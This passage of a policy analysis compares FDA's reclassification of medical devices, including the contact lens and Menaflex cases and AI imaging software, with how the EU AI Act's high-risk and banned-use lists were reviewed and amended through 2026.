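*Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, by the health economist Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution, discusses an earlier version of the study and points to a change in the injury data. FDA's MAUDE database began including reports from hospitals in 1991, from distributors and volunteers in 1993, and from manufacturers only in 1996, when many of the moves to class I took place. Trends before and after 1996 are therefore hard to compare.

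Before the moves to class I, FDA received 0.14 hospitalisation reports per type per year, yet Rogers's preferred estimate is a fall of about 1.8. Reports cannot fall below zero, so most of the estimated fall must come from a rise in reports about the comparison devices. If manufacturers sent more reports about those devices once the database included them, the moved devices would look safer even if nothing about them had changed.

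Rogers's later version answers part of this objection. Serious events also fell in reports from sources other than manufacturers, and they still fell when adjusted for the number of procedures in the 15 device types where that was possible. Recalls dropped by about half, but only from about seven years after the move, and there are no recall data from before 2000 for comparison. Rogers treats the lack of any change in 2015 as evidence for liability, but it would also be expected if the improvement in the 1990s came from the change in reporting. The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that these moves to class I did no large harm, and weaker evidence that they made devices safer.

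Fiedler also doubted that the results for moves from class III to class II would apply to other devices, because the types FDA moved were very different from those it left in class III. Rogers accepts a version of this point and describes the estimates as effects on the lower-risk devices within each class. Fiedler was somewhat less worried about the moves from class II to class I, but wondered why FDA had classified those types differently from their "matched" comparisons.

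The estimates have changed considerably between versions. The economics blog Marginal Revolution praised an early draft as "important and impressive" in *FDA Deregulation Increases Safety and Innovation and Reduces Prices* (2022). The table compares the version Rogers released in November 2023 with the latest one.

| Result | November 2023 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, III to II | +200% | +141% to +302% |
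| New firms, III to II | Tenfold increase | +600% |
| Patents, II to I | +40% | +62% |
| Patent quality, II to I | Tenfold improvement | Citations +87% |
| New firms, II to I | +200% | +72% |
| Procedure prices, II to I | −25% | −32% |

The direction of each result stayed the same, so the finding that lighter duties bring in more firms looks more reliable than any single percentage. Estimates of the total benefit are much less reliable. In a summary of the February 2023 version, Rogers suggested that moving all 2,500 class II types down could be worth up to $55 billion a year. Nine months later the figure was $132 billion, or 77% of what Americans spend on devices. Both figures assume that results from a small group of low-risk types would hold for all of class II. Fiedler also questioned how Rogers valued the benefits, since the calculation counted 20% of the market value of new patents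 as profit and left out changes in quality other than adverse events.

### AI software that reads medical images

FDA has also moved AI software to a lower class. Computer-aided detection software marks parts of a scan that may show disease, for the radiologist to look at again. FDA approved the first such program in June 1998 as a class III device. In January 2020, FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* moved this software to class II for four uses: finding breast cancer on mammograms, breast lesions on ultrasound, lung nodules on X-rays and tooth decay on dental X-rays.

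RAPS reported that when FDA proposed the move in 2018, it had found only three recalls of the software since 1998, none in the most serious class, and a single adverse event report. RAPS also reported that the agency thought the software had a safety profile similar to that of detection programs already in class II, such as those for chest X-rays. But a single report in 20 years is weak evidence of how often the programs failed, since missed tumours seldom lead to reports.

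The special controls are a better reason for the move, because they require each maker to measure its software's errors before sale. The maker must describe its algorithm and its limitations, choose the test methods in advance and show that the software improves the performance of the people reading the scans. The test images must include enough cases from important groups of patients to give a confidence interval for each group, because an overall average can hide a weakness in one of them. Even if a program finds all 60 tumours in one group, its true miss rate for that group could still be as high as 5%, by the 3/*n* rule. The label must also warn of situations in which the software may fail, such as poor image quality.

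A professional society supported the move but asked FDA to require data from clinical use when necessary, periodic retraining for doctors, and a process for checking that the software keeps working as expected. FDA refused all three. It reasoned that it had not required follow-up studies in nearly 20 years of regulating the software in class III, and that nothing in that time had suggested a need for them. This argument is partly circular, since the missing studies were the most likely way to find a problem. Testing before sale also cannot show how the software will perform on scanners that a hospital buys five years later. FDA left makers to consider how to evaluate such changes but kept its power to order a study under section 522.

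Many newer kinds of AI software never go through premarket approval, because their makers use the De Novo route to enter class II directly. In February 2018, FDA placed software that alerts doctors to urgent scans in class II (FDA, 2020). In June 2026 it did the same for software that labels anatomy on live ultrasound images while an anaesthetist numbs part of a patient's body (FDA, 2026). The special controls for that software include a warning against relying too heavily on its output (listed on the same page as FDA's *Medical Devices; Anesthesiology Devices; Classification of the Adjunctive Pain Measurement Device*, 2026). In April 2026, FDA put digital therapy for amblyopia, or lazy eye, in class II. De Novo spares such products a long wait in the wrong class, but FDA has to write their special controls without the two decades of experience it had with detection software.

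### Moves made final from 2024 to 2026

FDA's table lists five final moves to a lower class in 2024 and 2025, and FDA has since made at least two more.

| Year | Device moved from class III to class II |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Tests that measure cytomegalovirus in transplant patients |
| 2024 | Ultrasound devices that destroy tissue in the eye to treat glaucoma |
| 2025 | Hepatitis B antigen tests |
| 2025 | Hepatitis B antibody tests |
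| 2025 | Hepatitis B genetic tests |
| 2026 | Non-invasive bone growth stimulators |
| 2026 | Gene tests that help doctors choose a cancer drug |

Five of the seven are laboratory tests. Special controls suit such tests well, because makers can check a test against samples whose true results they already know. Mistakes can still be serious. According to PolicyRisk's *Cancer Tests Downgraded to Class II* (2026), the August 17 order covers tests that doctors use with particular approved cancer drugs, so a wrong result could lead to the wrong treatment.

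Bone growth stimulators, which help broken bones heal, are harder to check in a laboratory, so FDA made clinical data one of the special controls. But PolicyRisk's *FDA Downgrades Bone Stimulators to Easier Approval Class* explains that FDA considered extra surveillance after sale unnecessary because of the clinical data and the devices' long history, so makers only have to file the usual injury reports. Those reports are unlikely to reveal a stimulator that doesn't work.

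## How industry influences classification

Companies have a lot of money at stake in a device's class, and they hold much of the evidence about it. They can petition FDA, comment on its proposals, release or withhold data, speak to its advisory panels and ask members of Congress for help. Their fees also fund part of FDA's budget. Much of this involvement is useful because FDA relies on manufacturers for much of what it knows about devices.

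Companies don't all want the same class, though. A firm that has already paid for premarket approval may prefer to keep a device type in class III, because every new competitor must then pay a similar cost. Newcomers usually want the lower class. Both groups took part in the long dispute over how to classify contact lenses.

### Why contact lenses took a decade to move

FDA approved the first soft contact lens, made by Bausch & Lomb, in 1971. It then regulated new kinds of lens as drugs, and in 1976 Congress put all devices regulated this way into class III. These included soft lenses and gas-permeable lenses, a rigid kind that lets oxygen reach the eye. Ordinary hard lenses did not go into class III because Americans had worn them since the early 1950s with few injuries.

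A trade group, the Contact Lens Manufacturers Association, petitioned FDA to move gas-permeable lenses to class II. In 1982 FDA went further and proposed class I, but it withdrew the proposal in December 1983, saying there was too little valid public evidence. The association sued and lost. In *Contact Lens Mfrs. Ass'n v. Food & Drug Admin* (1985), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, blamed the association's troubles on the law's intricacy and the broad discretion Congress had given FDA.

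Much of the better evidence was in the confidential applications of companies that had already won approval. *The Role of Federal Policy*, a chapter in a 1984 case study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, explains that the larger manufacturers ran almost all the clinical studies of lenses. Other companies could not use those studies without permission. FDA had the studies in its files but could not rely on them to reclassify the lenses. The problem remained in October 1993, when an advisory panel discussed reclassifying them. Rogers quotes the panel's minutes, which record that key data "were not publicly available for use" and that FDA had waited ten years to make the announcement.

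The firms that owned the data also had reason to oppose the move. Makers with approved gas-permeable lenses were the main critics of FDA's proposal during public comment, and the association hinted in court that these makers' political influence had changed FDA's position. *The Role of Federal Policy* also says that approved firms had a "vested interest" in a high barrier, but it attributes the delay mostly to the complexity of the law and only "to a lesser extent" to their opposition.

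Congress ended the deadlock in 1990 by reversing the default. It told FDA to collect safety and effectiveness data from manufacturers and to move daily-wear contact lenses into class II unless the agency published a finding by November 28, 1993 that they belonged in class III. FDA published no such finding, and the following March it issued the required order, *Medical Devices; Reclassification of the Daily Wear Soft and Daily Wear Nonhydrophilic* (1994). The order covered soft and gas-permeable daily-wear lenses but left extended-wear lenses, which people keep in overnight, in class III. Under the new rule, a company could no longer help keep daily-wear lenses in class III simply by keeping its data private.

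Large firms gained most from the delay. According to *Producers of Contact Lenses*, another chapter of the 1984 study, Bausch & Lomb had at least 40% of the soft lens market in 1982 and Syntex had about 80% of the gas-permeable market. A small company that bought its plastic from a supplier still had to spend $250,000 to $350,000 on clinical trials, and a full set of studies cost $1 million or more. Many small laboratories that made hard lenses could not afford this and shrank or closed as customers switched to newer lenses. Others sold the new lenses under exemptions meant for clinical trials, with little accountability to FDA for the results.

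The strict class did not, however, protect Bausch & Lomb from other large companies. Its share of the soft lens market had been 61% in 1978, and the wholesale price of a soft lens fell from $68.70 in 1975 to $30 in 1982. Rogers links the 1994 reclassification to the rise of Johnson & Johnson's Acuvue brand. Johnson & Johnson's lens company had only about 2% of the soft lens market in 1982. But Acuvue was launched in the late 1980s, so reclassification can explain only part of its success.

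FDA's power to demand data did not let outsiders check it. In 1991 the agency ordered makers of lens-care solutions to submit safety and effectiveness information (FDA, 1997). When it later proposed moving the solutions to class II, Charles Kyper, a former head of reclassification at FDA, complained that the proposal neither summarised nor listed the evidence. The Gray Sheet's *Scientific basis for contact lens accessory downclassification questioned by ex-FDAer Charles Kyper* reported his objection that nobody could support or challenge the move without seeing that evidence.

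### What petitioners want

Ethicon, which made about 80% of the absorbable sutures sold in the United States, acted much like the approved lens makers. It already had premarket approval for its own brand. When a petition led FDA to propose moving absorbable sutures to class II, Ethicon took an active part in the proceedings and then sued to stop the move.

Companies with an approved device sometimes seek a lower class, even though this helps competitors enter the market. Rogers describes how Centocor, a biotechnology company, tried to get blood tests for tumour markers moved to a lower class after an initial premarket approval, probably so that later tests could use the 510(k) route. A company that expects to launch many follow-up products may save more from a lower class than it loses to new competitors. Other petitioners have relied on existing evidence. Alto Development cited established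 standards for the material when it asked FDA to reclassify stainless-steel sutures. An association of orthopaedic manufacturers, with support from a surgeons' academy, cited years of clinical experience with screws used to treat spinal deformities in children.

Patents jumped in the year FDA announced a petitioned move, which suggests that some companies timed their petitions to suit inventions they had ready. Because of this jump, Rogers left petitioned moves out of the main comparison. In the long run, patents rose more than twice as much after petitioned moves as after moves that FDA started itself. The timing suggests that petitioners were pursuing their own interests, but it doesn't show that they were wrong about the device. Companies may know better than FDA where the strict class is holding back useful products, and the larger long-run increase fits that explanation too. It would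 help to know whether injuries rose more after petitioned moves than after others, but the main safety estimates also leave out petitioned moves.

It is also hard to separate reclassifications that began with a petition from those that FDA initiated. Rogers counts daily-wear soft lenses among the ones FDA initiated. But the 1994 order that reclassified them also covered the gas-permeable lenses that manufacturers had petitioned about more than a decade earlier, and Congress had set the deadline for both.

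### Cost figures and fees

Arguments for moving devices to a lower risk class often cite the FDA-related costs that Rogers uses, $24 million for 510(k) clearance and $75 million for premarket approval. Both figures come from a 2010 survey by Josh Makower, a device entrepreneur and investor, and colleagues. Trade associations for device makers and venture capital firms supported it. Their interest in cheaper review is a reason to check the figures carefully, but not to dismiss them.

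The 204 companies in the survey reported their own costs. Most were early-stage companies, which often develop novel products and have to learn FDA's procedures as they go, so their costs are a poor guide to what a large manufacturer spends on a small change to an existing device. HHS's 2021 estimate for preparing a 510(k) submission covers a narrower set of activities, and its upper end, $4 million, is a sixth of the survey's average.

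The survey also seems to have counted costs broadly. Companies reported spending a total of $31 million to bring a 510(k) device from concept to market and $94 million for a device with premarket approval, so they attributed almost four-fifths of their spending to FDA. They also reported that premarket approval took an average of 54 months from their first contact with FDA, and the survey put the cost of waiting at $1.3 million a month. Over 54 months, that comes to $70 million, close to the full $75 million. The $75 million may therefore include most of what a company spent while seeking approval, such as trials it would have needed anyway to convince doctors and insurers.

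A regulator that used $75 million for *C*, the cost of strict duties, could therefore put too many ordinary devices in a low class. The ratio of the two routes' costs is somewhat more useful than the dollar amounts, because a bias that inflates both figures by the same proportion would cancel out. But companies usually take riskier and more complicated products through premarket approval, so the threefold difference partly reflects differences between the products.

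Companies also pay FDA fees for device reviews, which Congress introduced in 2002. FDA negotiates the terms with industry before each five-year renewal, and the 2012 renewal also changed the reclassification procedure. The negotiations give companies a regular say in how quickly FDA works, but it is hard to show that fees have changed the class of any particular device. GAO's figures from 2005 and 2009 suggest that FDA lost about $197,000 in standard fees when a submission went through 510(k) instead of premarket approval, but saved about $850,000 in review costs. FDA therefore has its own financial reason to move devices to a lower class.

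### Menaflex and pressure from Congress

Members of Congress can press FDA through hearings, investigations and its budget. The Institute of Medicine's *History of Medical-Device Legislation and Regulation in the United States* (2011) describes these pressures as a lasting force in device regulation. In the contact lens case, Congress acted openly by passing a law that applied to every manufacturer. Its members acted much less openly in the case of Menaflex, a collagen implant for repairing the meniscus, the cartilage that cushions the knee.

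In the early 1990s, FDA reviewers told ReGen Biologics, the New Jersey company that made the Menaflex implant, that the device would probably need premarket approval. ReGen began a randomised trial comparing the implant with the standard operation, in which a surgeon removes the damaged part of the meniscus. The reviewers thought the early results did not show that the implant worked. In 2005 ReGen tried the 510(k) route instead, arguing that Menaflex was a type of surgical mesh. The argument had some basis, because FDA had by then cleared meshes for several new parts of the body, including the shoulder.

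FDA rejected ReGen's first submission in 2006 and its second in August 2007. FDA's *Review of the ReGen Menaflex* (2009), an internal investigation, quotes the reasons for the second rejection. A year after surgery, patients with the implant had 73% of their meniscus tissue, compared with an assumed 50% in the other group, but the extra tissue had no demonstrated clinical benefit. ReGen had also refused to submit all its trial data, which the reviewers accepted because FDA had limited power to demand such data in a 510(k) review.

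ReGen then went over the reviewers' heads. Four New Jersey lawmakers urged FDA's commissioner, Andrew von Eschenbach, to intervene, as Lincoln Daily News (2009) reported. FDA's own chronology gives the dates of what followed (FDA):

| Date in 2008 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 23 | ReGen meets the commissioner and other officials |
| July 23 | ReGen files a third submission |
| September 22 | The head of device evaluation recommends rejection |
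| November 14 | An advisory panel meets |
| December 15 | The head of device evaluation recommends clearance |
| December 18 | The director of FDA's device centre clears Menaflex |

The commissioner ordered a fast review by outside advisers and let ReGen give input on the panel's members, according to the National Center for Health Research's *FDA Reports Political Pressure Over Implant*. The investigation found that FDA had failed to respond properly to outside pressure, had excluded some people from parts of the scientific debate and had relied too heavily on the panel. It did not establish that lobbying had changed the decision, but officials had recorded their reasons so poorly that FDA could not rule it out.

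ReGen officials told Medical Device Daily that the dispute came from the application's long history and from reviewers' resistance to a change in the implant's proposed use. FDA's investigation partly supports their complaint of unfair treatment. In 2006 the reviewers rejected the application five days before a scheduled meeting with ReGen, then held the meeting without mentioning the rejection. FDA withdrew the rejection within days because the reviewers had skipped the usual request for more information. Such treatment gives a company a fair reason to appeal to someone more senior, but it is less clear why the company should help choose the panel.

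FDA reviewed the implant again and rescinded the clearance in 2010. By the time the courts had decided the case, ReGen had gone bankrupt and another company owned the implant. A district court sided with FDA in 2013 because the agency had acted within a reasonable time, but the appeals court reversed the ruling in *Ivy Sports Medicine v. Burwell*, as FDA Law Blog's *Court of Appeals Holds that FDA Does Not Have Inherent Authority* (2014) reported. The reclassification procedure protects companies from arbitrary reversals, but here it also made it harder for FDA to undo a decision it thought outside pressure might have tainted.

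### Who has pressed for changes to the AI tiers

Governments have argued for lighter AI tiers on behalf of their own companies. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, July 2025) reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher compute threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, through a delegated act that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission preferred to handle the threshold separately from its wider plan to simplify EU digital rules.

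France and Germany were asking for much the same thing as the small lens makers. A higher threshold would help European companies whose models were approaching or just above the old one, while developers of the largest models would probably stay in the strict tier. Large AI companies have sought lighter treatment too. In a 2022 paper sent to EU officials, OpenAI argued that its language model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could use it in high-risk ways.

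Companies also pressed for delay before the EU amended the AI Act in 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, signed an open letter asking the Commission to pause the Act's main duties for two years. That November, more than 100 civil society groups and trade unions opposed the Commission's simplification plans, which they saw as a retreat from fundamental rights. The EU postponed the high-risk duties in 2026, giving the companies much of what they had asked for. The letter may not have been the reason, because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late.

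### Telling information from influence

Companies sometimes supply evidence that hurts their own sales. In the 1980s the Contact Lens Institute, which represented the six largest lens makers, paid for a study of ulcerative keratitis, a dangerous inflammation of the cornea. Each year it affected 20.9 of every 10,000 people with extended-wear soft lenses and 4.1 of every 10,000 with daily-wear ones (FDA). In 1989 FDA urged people to wear extended-wear lenses for no more than seven days at a time, down from 30, and the makers informally agreed to change their labels (*7-Day Limit for Wearing Contact Lenses Urged by FDA*, Los Angeles Times). The result gave FDA a reason to treat the two kinds of lens differently, which may have suited companies that already had approval for extended-wear lenses. But outside researchers ran the study and its results were public, so FDA did not need to trust the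 sponsors' motives.

A company's request for a lower tier, without supporting evidence, is only weak evidence that the current tier is too strict. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a tier is too strict, and a company would ask for a lower one 95% of the time if it were and 90% of the time if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the company's request raises the probability only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. If an expert with no financial stake would ask 60% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second, the expert's request raises it to 75%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a regulator should give more weight to independent support.

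Bertuzzi reported that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned of the technology's dangers, wanted to revise the EU's compute threshold and let developers rebut the classification. Their support for a change makes it hard to dismiss the French and German position as mere lobbying. But revising the threshold need not mean raising it, so a regulator would have to check which change the experts support before citing them in support of that position.

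One test of whether information or pressure changed a decision is whether the regulator would have decided the same way if the evidence had come from someone with nothing to gain. Applying this test requires a record of what the regulator knew at each stage and who had contacted it. In the Menaflex case, the head of device evaluation changed position on the device between September and December 2008. If FDA had recorded which evidence or argument from the panel justified the change, outsiders could have judged whether it was a good reason. For a new compute threshold, the Commission could publish its technical case, its contacts with companies and governments, and a list of the models that would leave the strict tier. If tests that outsiders could repeat showed that those models posed little risk, their developers' lobbying for the change would matter much less.

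## How the EU AI Act's lists of high-risk and banned uses are revised

The Commission can change the entries in Annex III, the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, by delegated act. Only the European Parliament and the Council can add a new area to that list or ban a practice under Article 5, by passing a law. In the Act's first two years, the Commission did not amend Annex III, and Parliament and the Council made all the changes to the lists.

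| Change | Who decides | Legal test |
|---|---|---|
| Add or modify a high-risk use in a listed area | Commission | Risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed |
| Remove a high-risk use | Commission | No significant risk remains and overall protection does not fall |
| Change the conditions for an exemption | Commission | Concrete and reliable evidence, and overall protection does not fall |
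| Add an area to Annex III | Parliament and Council | None in the Act |
| Add or remove a ban | Parliament and Council | None in the Act |

### Adding and removing a high-risk use

Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, such as employment, education and border control. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, a copy of the amended legal text, gives the two conditions in Article 7 for adding a use. The use must fall in one of the eight areas, and its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must be at least as great as that of the uses already listed. The Commission judges the risk by eleven criteria, including how widely people use the system, what harm it has caused or could cause, whether a person can override it, and whether the people affected can opt out. The Commission must also consider the system's benefits and, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*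 shows, whether other EU law already prevents the harm or gives people redress.

These criteria take into account who suffers the harm, which a comparison of *pH* with *C* leaves out. The Commission must consider whether the people affected are in a weak position because of their age, status or economic circumstances. But the criteria have no weights, and Article 7 does not specify which listed use a new one should be compared with. It is therefore unclear whether a new use qualifies if it is riskier than some listed uses but safer than others.

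The test for removing a use is stricter. The Commission must find that the use no longer poses any significant risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection in EU law. Suppose, with invented numbers, that regulators scored risk from 0 to 100, the least risky listed use scored 60, and any score above 20 counted as significant. The Commission could not add a new use that scored 40, or remove a listed use whose score fell to 40. The choice legislators made in 2024 therefore decides the tier of uses in this middle range.

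The delegated-act step itself could be fairly quick. Under Article 97, as it stands in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), both institutions have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts at any time. That power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless either institution objects. Unlike US device law, Articles 7 and 97 give companies and citizens no right to petition for a change.

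It is unclear whether the Commission can use this power yet. Article 97 conferred it from August 2024, but Article 7 is in the part of the Act that applies to Annex III uses only from December 2, 2027, and artificialintelligenceact.eu gives that date for Article 7 itself. The Commission has not treated the date as preventing it from reviewing the list. Either way, a use added today would not be subject to high-risk duties until that date.

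### How providers exempt their own systems

A system can do something on the list and still stay out of the high-risk tier. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, and the provider, usually the company that develops it, makes that judgement. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
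- It detects patterns in past human decisions and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for one of the assessments on the list.

In recruitment, a tool that converts CVs to a single format might meet the first condition. The exemption never covers a tool that profiles applicants, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

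The provider must write down its assessment before it sells the system and must register the system in an EU database. No outside body has to agree with the assessment, and national authorities see it in full only if they ask for it. Under EU device law, by contrast, a notified body can dispute the manufacturer's choice of class for all but the lowest class.

The Commission may add or modify conditions if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems pose no significant risk. It must delete a condition if such evidence shows that deletion is necessary to maintain protection. Evidence for deletion will be hard to get because a provider that wrongly exempts its system also escapes the duties to monitor it and report serious incidents, which makes the mistake less likely to be discovered. The Omnibus also cut two items from the information that providers must register about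 exempted systems. Parliament and the Council wanted to reduce costs, but they kept the registration requirement and the authorities' right to request the provider's assessment.

The Commission missed Article 6's deadline of February 2, 2026 for guidelines on how to apply these rules. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* reports that the public could still comment on a draft until June 23. The guidelines cannot add a use to Annex III, but they could affect the tiers a good deal by stating that an existing entry covers a disputed system. The Commission can do that without showing that the system meets the Article 7 test or waiting out the three-month period for objections.

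### The yearly review

Unlike US device law, the AI Act sets a schedule for re-examining its tiers (European Commission, *Article 112*). The Commission must assess every year whether Annex III and the list of bans need changes, and report to Parliament and the Council. By August 2028, and every four years after that, it must also consider whether Annex III needs new or wider areas. It must review the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that.

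The European Commission published its first yearly review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), on May 20, 2026. It had missed an August 2025 deadline, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April*.

Article 112 also required the Commission's AI Office to develop an "objective and participative" method for judging risk. For Annex III, the Commission used the Article 7 criteria. The Act has no criteria for new bans, so the Commission devised two conditions. A practice must undermine EU values or fundamental rights in a way that the current bans do not cover, and other EU laws must not fully cover it either. Unlike the formula FDA used in the 1990s, the method has no scores or weights, so outsiders cannot reproduce the Commission's judgements from its data.

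The Commission first consulted the member states, mostly at meetings in May and June 2025. Most of those present saw no need for new bans, and nine confirmed this in writing. Many also saw no need to change Annex III, and seven of them put that in writing. Their main reason was that any change would be premature, because they had little evidence on whether the lists were right. The bans had applied only since February 2025 and nobody was enforcing them yet, while the high-risk duties had not started.

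A public consultation followed from June 6 to July 18, 2025, and drew 547 responses. Organisations sent 409 of them: 150 companies, 93 associations, 56 civil society groups, 24 research institutes, universities and think tanks, five consumer organisations, and 81 that chose "other". The remaining 138 came from individuals, including 35 independent experts, 34 providers of AI systems and 28 academics. Companies outnumbered consumer organisations by 30 to one, so the consultation probably produced better evidence about the cost of the high-risk tier than about the harm it might prevent.

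About 20% of respondents wanted to add to Annex III, and slightly more than 10% wanted new bans. Most did not support removing anything from Annex III or the list of banned uses. The Commission says that a "substantial number" found Annex III adequate, but it counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied. If half the respondents had skipped it, the 20% who wanted additions would have been 40% of those with an opinion. The review does not report how many skipped it, so the evidence that most respondents were satisfied is weak.

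### How the Commission sorted 3,791 incidents

For evidence of actual harm, the Commission consulted the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a database that uses AI to collect reports of harms and near misses, mostly from news stories. The Commission sorted the database's 3,791 incidents from January 1, 2024 to May 31, 2025 by which part of the law, if any, would deal with them.

| Group | Approximate share | Examples |
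|---|---|---|
| Outside the AI Act, or covered by other EU law | Almost half | Privacy breaches, copyright disputes, military uses |
| AI in regulated products | 10% | Medical devices, self-driving vehicles |
| Practices that are banned or might deserve a ban | 20% | Emotion recognition at work, sexual deepfakes, scams |
| Annex III areas | 10% | CV scanning, facial recognition of suspects |
| Unlabelled deepfakes and hypothetical harms | The remainder | Deepfakes without watermarks |

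The Commission looked more closely at the third and fourth groups, which together contained about 1,100 incidents. It judged that the list probably already covered a substantial portion of those in the Annex III areas, such as an algorithm that flagged housing benefit recipients for fraud and led to needless investigations. It judged some others, such as those involving cameras that detect traffic offences, to be less serious than the listed uses. But a considerable number fell in a listed area without clearly matching any listed use. Many of these were political disinformation campaigns, mostly using deepfake videos and images.

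The database is a weak guide to how often listed uses cause harm. It draws on news reports from around the world, and journalists can report a deepfake of a politician far more easily than a hiring program that rejects good applicants, who may not know a program was involved. Like FDA's MAUDE database, it also does not record how often people use each kind of system. Because the entries were brief, the Commission could not always tell which legal category fitted, so it mostly avoided giving exact proportions.

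The Commission was open about these limits but sometimes read too much into a lack of reports. After one member state raised AI for personalised learning, the Commission concluded that systems for people studying on their own mostly pose less risk than the listed uses, partly because it had found no incidents involving them. HHS made a similar inference about medical devices in 2021. But the news seldom covers harms such as a program steering a student towards material that is too easy. The Commission's conclusion may still be right, since such programs do not decide who gets a school place, but the lack of reported incidents adds little support for it.

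### The uses put under watch

The Commission left Annex III unchanged and marked a number of uses for monitoring.

| Use | Why the Commission did not act |
|---|---|
| Mental-support and companion chatbots | Existing rules cover some of them, and it wanted evidence on the rest |
| Emotion recognition in migration | Already high-risk, with no evidence that this is insufficient |
| Manipulative or addictive design | Existing bans and consumer law may cover the worst cases |
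| Scams | Existing bans may apply if the financial harm is significant |
| Tenant screening, access to utilities, other kinds of insurance | It wanted data on harm, and the guidelines may clarify some cases |
| Debt collection | It wanted to know how widely firms use such systems and whom they harm |
| Infrastructure systems that are not safety components | It wanted data on use and harm |
| Licences for driving, firearms or explosives | Little evidence of high risk |
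| Political disinformation | Other rules address part of the risk, and the guidelines may clarify the rest |
| Tools for making malware | Cybersecurity law seems to cover the risk |

Several existing rules cover some mental-support chatbots but leave others out. One member state asked whether these chatbots should be high-risk, and the question came up repeatedly in the consultation. The Medical Device Regulation probably applies if a company markets its chatbot as a treatment for a specific condition. The existing bans may apply if a chatbot manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities and causes significant harm. Chatbots that recognise emotions are already in Annex III. The Commission found that most of the others fit no listed use. Their providers still have to tell users that they are talking to a machine, which may reduce some of the risk, but a lonely or suicidal person can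 know this and still rely on the chatbot's advice.

The Commission decided to collect more evidence before considering a change to Annex III, but evidence of harm might not be enough to let it act. A companion chatbot sold to the public does not obviously belong to any of the annex's eight areas. If it belongs to none, the Commission cannot add it by delegated act, and Parliament and the Council would have to create a new area. The Commission does not have to report on the need for new areas until August 2028.

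The review also identified a potential gap that the Commission said needed further analysis. Article 5 already banned AI systems that use manipulation, or exploit people's vulnerabilities, in ways that cause significant harm. The Commission concluded that these bans do not cover systems that produce images of child sexual abuse, or sexual images of real people without their consent. Such systems don't manipulate the victim, who may have no contact with them.

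### What Parliament and the Council changed in July 2026

Parliament and the Council were already working on the problem. In March, according to Bertuzzi, the Commission had told a member of the European Parliament by letter that the bans did not cover sexual deepfakes, and lawmakers and governments were pushing to add a ban on them to the AI Omnibus. The negotiators reached the agreement described in Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes* before the Commission published its review. The Omnibus became law in July, about eight months after the Commission proposed it.

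The law's new bans cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A provider breaks the rule if it designs a system for this purpose, or if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such output without major technical changes and the provider has no reasonable safeguards. These bans began to apply on December 2, 2026.

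The safeguards condition is unusual for a ban. A general image generator is banned only if it lacks adequate safeguards, so its provider can take it out of the banned tier by improving them. FDA similarly considers whether special controls can make a device safe enough for class II. The standard for adequate safeguards will also rise over time, because Parliament and the Council measure them against the state of the art.

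The new, narrower definition of "safety component" excludes AI used only for convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A program that only tunes a boiler to save fuel would normally fall outside the high-risk tier, but it would still be high-risk if a fault in it could make the boiler explode.

The same definition matters for the Annex III entry on AI used as a safety component in roads, water, gas, electricity and digital networks. Some respondents to the consultation had wanted this entry to cover more than safety components, and the Commission had decided to monitor the idea until it had data. Less than two months later, Parliament and the Council adopted a definition that may narrow the entry.

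AI in machinery stays in the high-risk tier, but most of the Act's duties no longer apply to it directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. If it does so in full and on time, protection should be about the same. For other products, such as medical devices, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where it can limit duties under the AI Act because the product's own law already gives equal protection.

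The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to fixed dates in December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission had proposed that duties for Annex III uses begin six months after it confirmed that technical standards and other support were ready, and by December 2, 2027 at the latest. Parliament and the Council kept only the final date. Companies can plan around a fixed date more easily, but the duties will not start earlier if the standards are ready sooner.

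### The evidence behind each change

| Change | Reason the legislators gave | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| New bans | The spread of "nudification" apps and the harm to women and children | Reported incidents and a legal analysis of the gap |
| Narrower "safety component" | An unclear definition could put too many systems in the high-risk tier | The wording itself, with no count of affected systems |
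| Machinery | Two laws might overlap | A comparison of their requirements |
| Postponement | Standards and national authorities were late | Missed deadlines that anyone could check |

The new bans had the strongest evidence of harm, and they also needed less evidence than most changes would. A regulator assessing a hiring program has to estimate how often it makes unfair decisions and whether people would have done better. A nudification app causes harm every time it works as intended, so the probability of harm, *p*, is close to 1. Banning it also does little harm, because few people would lose a legitimate use. The Commission's review therefore helped mainly by explaining why the existing bans did not apply, which it had already done in March.

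There was also good evidence for the postponement, but it concerned cost. Parliament and the Council argued that starting without standards or working authorities would make compliance significantly more expensive. That is plausible, because a company can't easily show that it complies when nobody has said how to measure compliance. But the law's explanatory recitals don't estimate the extra cost or the harm that unregulated high-risk systems might cause during the 16-month delay, and without both figures nobody can tell whether the delay was too long.

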